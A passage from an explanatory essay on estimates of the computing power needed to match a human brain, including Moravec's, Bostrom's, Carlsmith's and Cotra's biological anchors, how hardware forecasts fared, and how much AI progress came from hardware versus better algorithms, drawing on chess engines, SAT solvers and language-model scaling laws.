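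These experiments support the view that a collective is mostly a way to use more computing, or to use it sooner. Ten agents working in parallel can finish some jobs in a tenth of the time, a speedup that comparisons at equal computing don't measure. Groups may also help when a job is too big for one model to keep track of. But the tests involved at most tens of minutes of work, and nobody has run a controlled comparison on anything as large as a scientific field. A million agents working for a year might discover useful forms of organisation that five agents with a small budget would not.

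### Bostrom's ranking of the routes

In 2014 Bostrom thought machine intelligence would probably reach superintelligence first. He was confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several of the technologies it needed didn't exist. For AI, somebody might in principle have the right insight at any time. He expected biological enhancement to produce at most weak forms of superintelligence and to matter mainly by giving the world more capable scientists. He expected better networks and organisations to help in much the same way. He thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to be a source of superintelligence.

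The ranking has held up well. AI has advanced much faster than any of the biological routes. The best brain maps still cover only a fly's brain and a speck of mouse cortex, so his prediction that emulation was at least fifteen years away will probably hold. His separation of AI from networks may be the least accurate part, because the most active research on collective intelligence now concerns groups of AI agents.

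Some people hope that emulation could make the arrival of advanced AI safer, which would require emulations to arrive first, or at least early enough to help. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers using emulations to provide trusted human thinking on a large scale during a critical period. At present, AI mostly helps emulation rather than the reverse, since the fall in the cost of mapping brains depends on AI that traces neurons. If AI keeps improving faster than brain scanning, advanced AI will probably help build the first human emulation.

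## How much computing a human-level mind needs

Published estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts (2015). Most of this spread comes from different assumptions about what the computer would have to do.

The approach that needs the least computing is to work out what a piece of brain tissue does and write an efficient program that does the same, as Moravec did with the retina. Programmers who don't know what the tissue does could simulate each of its neurons. If they don't know which features of a neuron matter, they could simulate its chemistry too. Someone who knew nothing about brains could in principle repeat the evolutionary search that produced them. Each approach requires less understanding than the one before but far more computing. Computing power can therefore replace McCarthy's missing ideas, but the amount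 needed soon becomes absurdly large.

### Counting the brain's signals

In 1998 Bostrom calculated an upper limit by counting the signals that pass between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He put this at 10^17 operations per second, counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because many of the signals repeat one another. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

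Bostrom's lower limit was Moravec's 10^14. He saw no reason to think the retina wastes more of its signals than the cortex, and if anything he expected the opposite, since evolution has probably optimised edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought. But 10^14 is enough only for programs that replace whole groups of neurons. He pointed out that if programmers had to build a whole brain before they found these shortcuts, the shortcuts would come too late to help with the first human-level AI.

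The figure of 100 signals per second is the least certain number in the calculation. More recent work puts the average between 0.1 and 1. At one signal per second, Bostrom's method gives 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. His estimate could also be too low, because the exact timing of signals may matter. Bostrom estimated that tracking time to the nearest millisecond would require ten times as much computing, but he didn't raise his estimate because he thought his other inputs were too high.

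### Simulating more of the detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation lists eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum states. Experts at their workshop found three of these levels most plausible, and AI Impacts reports the roadmap's computing estimates for each. Tracking when each neuron fires would take 10^18 FLOP/s. Adding the voltages and electric currents in every part of the neuron would raise that to 10^22 FLOP/s, and adding the concentrations of chemicals would raise it to 10^25 FLOP/s.

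For the second level, they divide the brain's neurons into short stretches called compartments and update each one ten thousand times a second:

10^15 compartments × 1,000 operations × 10,000 updates per second = 10^22 FLOP/s

Tracking every molecule in a brain would take about 10^43 operations per second. These figures measure the computing needed to simulate the tissue, which can be far more than the useful computing the tissue does. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would overwhelm any supercomputer, although the calculator only does arithmetic. The estimates for more detailed simulations matter to someone who wants to copy a brain without understanding it, but they are very little help in estimating how much computing intelligence requires.

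### Carlsmith's four methods

The most careful survey of the question is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

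He used four methods.

Carlsmith has most trust in estimating the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, this takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes a similar amount, at 100 to a million operations per second for each of 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith thinks learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling probably fit within the same range, because many of those processes are slower or less precise.

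One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to scale up from the retina. Carlsmith thinks Moravec's figure of a billion operations per second is too low for everything the retina does, since the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether we compare neurons, synapses, volume or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain, and scaling up the neural networks' figures gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

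Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex. An efficient image-recognition network needs about 10^9 operations per image, so processing ten images a second takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If matching people at this task would take a hundred times more, and the brain uses 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity for it, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls the assumptions behind these two adjustments "very made-up", and other reasonable choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

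**Physical limits.** Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, even a perfectly efficient computer with the same power could not exceed about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit isn't strict, because a computer can in theory do many operations while erasing very few bits. But it is a good reason to doubt estimates like 10^28 FLOP/s, which comes from counting the possible states of the protein tubes inside cells.

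**Communication.** Carlsmith only sketches this method. Moving information is a large part of what brains and computers do, so the brain's ability to do it might indicate how much computing the brain does. One adviser's rough comparison with a graphics chip suggests 10^14 or less. Another comparison, with supercomputers, suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. The low end still seems more plausible than the high end, because engineers don't have to build with slow cells that grow from a single egg, as evolution did.

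### Repeating evolution

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered what it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. He supposed that about 10^25 neurons, mostly in insects and other small animals, would have to run through a billion years of evolution while the computer ran for one year. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, so the computer would need:

10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s

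With cruder or more detailed models, his range is 10^31 to 10^44. He didn't think a century of Moore's law would be enough.

Simulating evolution once may not produce a human-level mind. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence must live on a planet where it evolved. We would therefore observe the same history whether evolution succeeds on every Earth-like planet or on only one in a trillion. If it succeeds on one in a million, an engineer might have to run the whole simulation about a million times. Moravec's examples of octopuses and crows don't remove this worry, because only our own lineage has reached human-level intelligence.

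Almost all of these estimates are far below the cost of evolution:

| What the computer does | Source | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| does the same job as groups of about 1,000 neurons | Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 |
| handles every signal between neurons | Bostrom, 1998 | 2.5 × 10^17, given as 10^17 |
| simulates when each neuron fires | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 |
| adds voltages and currents inside neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^22 |
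| adds chemical concentrations | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^25 |
| models the signalling that matters for tasks | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| scales up from the retina | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| scales up from the visual cortex | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| uses the brain's energy with perfect efficiency | Carlsmith, 2020 | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
| matches the brain's communication | Carlsmith, 2020 | from 10^14 or less to 3 × 10^17 |
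| repeats evolution in one year | Bostrom, 2014 | 10^31 to 10^44 |

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

In 1976 Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in a decade, for about a million dollars. In 1978 he still expected it to take ten years. His target at the time was about 10^12 operations per second. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, was the first computer to reach that speed, in December 1996.

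The price he predicted took even longer to arrive. In the late 1990s the US government ordered a machine for $94 million that would run at 3 × 10^12 operations per second, twice the speed of the fastest then running. That price works out to about $31 million per trillion operations per second. By 2004, when Virginia Tech built its cluster of Macintoshes, the same speed cost about $600,000 per trillion. Moravec's prediction was ten years too early for speed and up to eighteen years too early for price, largely because he had expected costs to fall a hundredfold within five years.

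Moravec's later forecasts were much better. He recalled in 2004 that by the end of the 1970s he had decided the necessary supercomputer was about twenty years away, if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories put into theirs. ASCI Red, the supercomputer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, arrived almost on time. In 1988 he predicted 10^13 operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. According to Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (2009), graphics chips already offered about 2 × 10^12 operations per second for around $500, so $2,500 worth of them would have met his target at least a decade early.

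Bostrom's dates came from a simple extrapolation. He started with the fastest computer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12, and let the speed double every twelve or eighteen months. It takes a little over 17 doublings to reach 2.5 × 10^17, which gives 2015 at the faster rate and about 2024 at the slower one. Those are the dates he published for 10^17, so he seems to have used the figure before rounding. Both of his windows were right:

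| Forecast | Target | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 for $1 million | 1986 | speed in 1996, price by 2004 |
| Moravec, late 1970s | about 10^12 in a supercomputer | about 1998 | 1996 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | by 2009 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a home computer | before 2030 | 2025, on one measure |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 in a supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005, at 2.6 × 10^14 |
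| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 in a supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Fugaku, 2020, at about 4 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 for $1 billion | 2008 or 2023 | Frontier, 2022, for about $600 million |

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, cost about $1 billion including development. El Capitan in California set a higher speed record of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2024.

Moravec's forecast for the home computer specified a machine costing about $1,000, or roughly $2,000 now, since prices in America have about doubled since he wrote. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers with a peak speed of about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a list price of $1,999. The card alone therefore costs about what he predicted for the whole machine. Whether it meets his forecast depends on what counts as an operation.

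### Why MIPS and FLOP/s are different units

Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose computer, which can do something different at every step. The RTX 5090 reaches its peak by doing the same thing to many numbers at once. It has 21,760 arithmetic units, and each can do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, 2.4 billion times a second:

21,760 × 2 × 2.4 billion ≈ 10^14

The units work in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If a program needs each result before it can choose the next step, nearly all of them are idle, and an ordinary processor would probably be faster. A computer's speed can vary greatly with the task. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS as a general-purpose computer.

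The difference matters less for brains than for most programs. Detecting edges at a million points in an image is the same small calculation repeated a million times, which suits a graphics card well. Simulated neurons are also fairly easy to update in parallel.

Memory is a more serious problem for the claim that Moravec's forecast came true. By his ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, a machine with a brain's speed would have about 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. Bostrom concluded that speed would be harder to provide than memory, but for graphics cards memory has been harder to provide.

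Memory was already a limit in 2005, when Eugene Izhikevich used 27 processors to simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections, so his program had to generate them again at every step. Simulating one second of activity took fifty days.

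### Running speed was not enough

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, but nobody had human-level AI to run on it. Moravec had already offered an explanation in 1998, when he wrote that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to produce one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Bostrom had also allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories to get machines this fast.

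Researchers could no longer blame a lack of powerful hardware after about 2017, when Nvidia began selling the V100, a chip that could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Thousands of researchers soon had access to one. They made rapid progress, but none of them found a program that could run a human-level mind on a single V100.

One possibility is that a mind needs much more than 10^14. Supercomputers have also passed 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, but if the right figure is 10^22 then no computer is fast enough yet. Present AI systems count against this explanation, because they do a great deal with surprisingly little. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters to produce each token. At two operations per parameter and 50 tokens a second, it runs at:

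37 billion × 2 × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is less than a twentieth of Moravec's figure. The model writes working programs and answers questions on almost any subject, and no software in 2005 could do either. But it isn't a human-level mind, so it doesn't prove that one could run at that speed.

Training the model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Blue Gene/L, then the fastest computer in the world, could have run the finished model easily if it had enough memory, but would have needed about 400 years at full speed to train it. Its owners also wouldn't have known how to build the model, because nobody had yet invented this kind of network.

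### Counting the training as well

Training an AI system usually takes far more computing than running it, so a forecast based on the brain needs to include training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, about a billion times as many.

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary on the blog Cold Takes, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating all the human work that speeds up science. This differs slightly from a human-level mind, because a system might automate science without matching humans in other abilities, such as humour.

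Cotra assumed the methods of 2020 and based her estimate on several comparisons with biology, or "anchors".

The lifetime anchor starts from the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, thirty years of brain activity comes to about 10^24 operations. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives a higher figure of about 10^27 FLOP for this anchor and reports that Cotra's median was about 10^28. One reason to estimate higher is that the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

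The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computing done by all animals' nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Cotra multiplied 10^25 FLOP/s, for all the animals alive at one time, by about 10^16 seconds (300 million years) and got 10^41 FLOP.

She put most of her weight on anchors based on neural networks. These assume a model that runs at about the speed of a brain, and estimate how many examples it would have to learn from. The training estimate depends heavily on how long the model has to act before its performance can be judged. Suppose it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples. Training takes 10^29 FLOP if each example lasts one second, and almost 10^34 if each lasts a day. Another anchor uses the size of the human genome to estimate the number of parameters.

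Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute has continued to grow fivefold a year, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is consistent with what Nvidia's chief executive said about GPT-6 Astra. A hundred thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform almost 10^27 operations if they ran at 40% of that speed for a hundred days.

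By this estimate, the largest training runs use more than a thousand times the simple lifetime figure of 10^24. They have reached CeSIA's 10^27 and are within a factor of four of Cotra's median, but the evolution anchor is still 40 trillion times larger. At fivefold growth a year, closing that gap would take about twenty years. The growth could not last that long, because training costs have been rising 3.5 times a year. If a run costs a billion dollars today, its equivalent twenty years from now would cost hundreds of thousands of times the world's annual output.

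The systems these runs produced are better than most people would have expected from the weights Cotra gave her estimates. They outperform experts at some difficult tasks, with far less training than the neural-network anchors required. This suggests that she gave the low estimates too little weight, though developers have also improved on the methods of 2020. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040.

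### What the anchors still assume

Epoch AI explains that Cotra's framework treats computing as the main bottleneck in AI progress. Someone who thinks the right method is missing will not accept that any amount of training is enough. Yudkowsky's objection that brains and machines use computing differently also applies to training.

The evolution anchor may not be a safe upper limit, even though evolution did produce human minds. Cotra's figure of 10^41 covers only the computation inside the animals. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the animals also needed a world to live in. A language model's training environment is little more than stored text, and a simple video game takes very little computing to run. Simulating weather, food, predators and bodies for hundreds of millions of years could take more computing than simulating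 the brains. Engineers could leave out most of this detail, but nobody knows how much they could leave out and still get intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom's point about luck is a second reason 10^41 might be too low.

The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main criticism was of its "ecumenical" approach, which gives some weight to every anchor. Suppose one anchor gives an estimate of 10^28 FLOP and another gives 10^36, with equal confidence. If they are rival theories and only one can be right, the forecast should have two peaks. If they are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, the usual statistical method gives a single peak at 10^32, which matches neither estimate. Cotra treated her anchors as rival theories, so her result depends heavily on the weights, which she set by her own judgement.

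A later post on Cold Takes, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms and defends the method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. This is its most reasonable use. The upper limit is less secure than it looks, but the lower limit was useful. In 2020 the largest training runs were thousands of times short of 10^27, and anyone who took the lifetime anchor seriously would have expected the next few years to matter a great deal.

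If developers keep to the current pace, they will probably reach 10^28 FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, in 2027. That would be the first test of the anchor at her median, though not an entirely fair one, because her figure was for the methods of 2020 and each training operation now achieves much more than it did then.

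## Whether progress has come from computing or from better methods

Today's largest training runs use far more operations than those of 2020, and each operation also achieves more. If Moravec was right, most of the progress should have come from the extra operations, whereas McCarthy's view would credit better methods. It is hard to tell which contributed more, because computing grew and methods improved over the same years.

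The cleanest test is to run a new program on an old machine. If it beats programs from the machine's era, the difference is due to software. Running an old program on a new machine likewise shows what hardware adds. When nobody can run the old programs any more, researchers collect published results from many years, note how much computing each used, and fit a curve.

Such curves can overstate the effect of computing power. Suppose hardware doubles in speed every year, which adds 20 points a year to a program's score, and better methods add another 20. A graph of the score against doublings of computing power would then be a straight line, rising 40 points with each one. Statistically, computing power would account for all of the variation in the score, although it produced only half of the gain.

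### Chess on a 1994 desktop

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, where only the differences between ratings matter. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% against them, and one rated 400 points above can expect 91%. Kasparov's rating was about 2850 when Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how slow a computer could be and still play at that level with a modern program, Stockfish 8, which searches ahead and doesn't use a neural network. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine and had it play about 10,000 games against older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. He then used published speed tests to convert the limits into MIPS. Stockfish needed 68 MIPS to reach a rating of 2850. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS, so with the right program it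 could have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer beat him.

Moravec put Deep Blue's power at 3 million MIPS, 44,000 times as much. McCarthy's claim that existing computers could do far more if people programmed them better was clearly true of chess. Stockfish's advantage over the best ordinary PC programs of the time was smaller but still large, at 100-fold to 1,000-fold, which is worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

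Hippke simulated the 486, with more memory than the original had. The advantage also shrinks on the slower machines of the 1980s, where no program can do much. A programmer in 1994 would also have had trouble finding Stockfish's methods, because its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, which takes a lot of computing.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much hardware and software have each contributed since the mid-1990s. Rebel 6, a strong program of that time, had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, which was about as fast as the 486. Stockfish 8 is about 435 points better on similar hardware, and modern hardware adds another 550. By this estimate, hardware produced 56% of the improvement and software 44%, though the ratings come from different lists and are not strictly comparable.

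Running old programs on new machines was harder. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first matched Rebel 6 against Stockfish 14 on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it is much worse but not by how much.

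A comparison of two versions of Stockfish worked better. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish between 2013 and 2021. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Hardware contributed three doublings and software five, so hardware accounted for three eighths of the improvement. Hippke gives a range of 30% to 50%. The games lasted only about half a minute each, and longer games might give a different answer.

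*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) fits a curve to the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that computing power explains 88% of the variation. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. In Hippke's experiment, eight times the computing power gave Stockfish 3 an extra 189 points, equivalent to about 209 for a tenfold increase. The two figures are close, so the curve probably doesn't exaggerate the effect of computing power by much.

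The computing that chess programs used grew about a hundred-million-fold over the whole period. At 209 points for each factor of ten, that growth accounts for about 1,700 of the 2,300 points they gained, or nearly three quarters. Some of this gain still came from programmers, because the paper measures computing in positions examined per second, which better code also raises. Hardware probably accounted for most of the gain in the early decades, as Moravec thought, and software has contributed about half or more since the 1990s.

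### Puzzles, weather, proteins and oil

Chess may not be typical. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that software had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in several areas where progress is easy to measure. Thompson and colleagues applied their method to four areas besides chess. The percentages they report are shares of the variation that computing power explains.

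| Task | Grace | Thompson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about half from hardware | 88% |
| Go | about half from hardware | 49% |
| Physics simulations | about half from hardware | |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year, hardware's share unclear | |
| Logic problems (SAT) | 5–15% better each year in competitions | |
| Planning problems with whole-number answers | software alone roughly doubled speed each year | |
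| Machine learning | slowing gains in accuracy, no division | |
| Weather forecasting | | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | | 87% |
| Oil exploration | | 85% |

Grace warns that people tend to report on the problems where software has improved quickly. The physics simulations and planning problems became examples because of their progress, so that progress was probably faster than usual. The logic competitions are more reliable evidence because the organisers chose the problems without knowing how well the programs would do.

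The logic problems also allow a direct comparison between better methods and better hardware. In a SAT problem, the task is to determine whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. In 2020 Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran programs from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so twenty years of better methods helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

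The high percentages from Thompson and colleagues warrant more caution. For weather, the average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and a tenfold increase in computing was associated with an improvement of a third of a degree. But satellite observations also got much better over those years, and the estimated effect of computing includes the effect of those observations. For protein folding, only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to use. Two of the five systems were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which used new methods as well as more computing. The oil figure covers only BP, because the data for its three rivals were too sparse or too erratic.

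The paper also supports its conclusion with evidence other than the curves. Weather forecasters test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they ask for a bigger computer, and oil companies would be unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help. This is good evidence that computing improves results, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from computing. The paper itself credits computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

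### How a scaling law works

Language models matter more to the dispute than chess or weather, because they are the most general AI systems so far. A language model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures how badly it does. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

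A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Ho and colleagues start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
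- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers find by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

If developers divide any extra computing sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the formula reduces to a simpler one. The part of the loss above E, which is the part that developers can do something about, shrinks as computing C grows:

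L − E = k / C^0.093

Here k is another constant. The exponent 0.093 comes from experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ten times the computing cuts the reducible loss by 19% (dividing it by 10^0.093, or 1.24). Halving it takes about 1,700 times the computing. Hoffmann's team, who used different text and split it into tokens differently, found an exponent of 0.154. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computing.

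Returns from computing alone diminish steeply, but they are predictable, which is why companies have been willing to pay for huge training runs. In the formula, a better method can either reduce the computing needed by the same factor at every scale or raise the exponent, so that the saving grows as the models get bigger.

### How fast methods have improved

Ho and colleagues fitted an extended scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D, by factors that grow exponentially with time. On this assumption, the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

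Between 2014 and 2023 that compounds to a 22,000-fold saving, while the computing that developers used grew about a million-fold. That is about 14 doublings from methods and 20 from computing. Another calculation in the paper averages how much each factor reduces the model's errors across every order in which the factors could be added. By that measure, computing accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement. Both results favour Moravec, though the contribution from better methods was also large.

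Nobody has observed a saving that large. The figure comes from extending a trend, and no two models in the data differ by even 10,000-fold in efficiency. Later models also used both better methods and more computing, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

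Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find where the saving came from. They took a small modern transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed improvements from it one at a time. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, gave a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements saved only 7.9-fold when combined, because some of them overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total stayed under 100-fold.

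Training models of different sizes revealed much of the missing progress. The experiments compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. This advantage keeps growing with scale because the transformer has a better scaling exponent, meaning its loss falls faster as computing increases.

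Extending these results to the training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives:

352 (transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance of model size and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The paper's own total is 3,360, and it attributes 88% of this, counted in doublings, to the first two factors, both of which grow with scale. But the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers a roughly million-fold range of computing. LSTMs might also do better at large sizes if people tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers.

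The paper compares its 3,360-fold total with the earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold saving and finds a 6.5-fold gap. The actual gap is wider, because the paper's total covers 2012 to 2023 and the earlier estimate starts only in 2014. At one halving every eight months, the earlier estimate would be about 90,000-fold over the full eleven years.

Part of the difference may come from better training text, which the experiments did not test and the curve can't separate from better methods. Most older web datasets differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, but one newer dataset's creators claim a tenfold gain, and in September 2026 Patel and Han published an essay called *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*. Choosing better text also takes ingenuity, though probably not the sort McCarthy meant.

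Published rates of improvement differ several-fold partly because they measure different things:

| What improved | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Computing to train an image classifier to the standard of 2012, over seven years | 1.7-fold |
| Computing to train a language model to a given loss (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8-fold |
| The same, compared with an LSTM, as training runs grow (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold |
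| The same, for small runs of 10^16 operations | about 1.3-fold |
| Price of running a model that reaches a given test score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5-fold to 10-fold |

The first figure comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that matching the winning image classifier of 2012 took 44 times less computing by 2019. The last figure is the price of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder.

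The choice of baseline can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. Many recent transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this roughly halves the computing needed at any size. If developers trained such models on larger and larger computers and invented nothing else, the models' efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

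This could also explain why progress in methods looks so smooth. Grace found that algorithms mostly improved in small steps. Many minor ideas could produce that pattern, but so could a single large idea whose value grows with computing, because computing grows steadily.

### Methods that need large machines

If many of the best methods only help much on large machines, the debate between Moravec and McCarthy has partly been about a false choice between computing power and better methods. An LSTM wastes most of a large computer's power, but using a transformer instead saves little on a small computer, where Ho and colleagues note that the LSTM can even be more efficient. A researcher in 2017 who had only a small machine could have tested both designs fairly and rejected the transformer, even though it works better on large machines.

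In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra computing on bigger models rather than more text. Two years later Hoffmann's team showed that developers should increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones, and later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models in his experiments. Ho and colleagues calculate that Hoffmann's rule cuts the computing needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four. Faster machines helped researchers find this better method, as Moravec had predicted they would.

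Other fields show a similar pattern. In the logic competitions that Grace studied, the best times for the slowest random problems improved greatly between contests, while problems that had taken less than a second generally took longer. In a 2021 survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, summarised by Ho and colleagues, Sherry and Thompson found that better methods mattered more for larger problems. For problems of moderate size, with about a million items, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware.

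Recent methods help small machines very little, which is awkward for McCarthy. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a decade of better methods may have made training runs of 10^16 operations only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have provided. Even a run of that size would have taken a PDP-10 more than three hundred years, so the methods that produced today's models would have been almost useless in 1976. Better methods for small machines may still exist, since language-model developers have had little reason to look for them.

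Moravec's side has a problem too, because somebody had to invent the transformer. Without it, computing would have to grow for nearly six years, at the recent rate of about fourfold a year, to make up a factor of 3,360. It might take longer in practice, because an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which makes it hard to spread the work over thousands of chips, and counting operations leaves this out. Even so, six years is much shorter than the indefinite wait McCarthy feared.

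Much of the gain came from one design. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, such large improvements are rare, and most others are small and overlapping. Nobody can tell from a smooth curve when the next large one will arrive, and researchers might have trouble finding it if computing stopped growing.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

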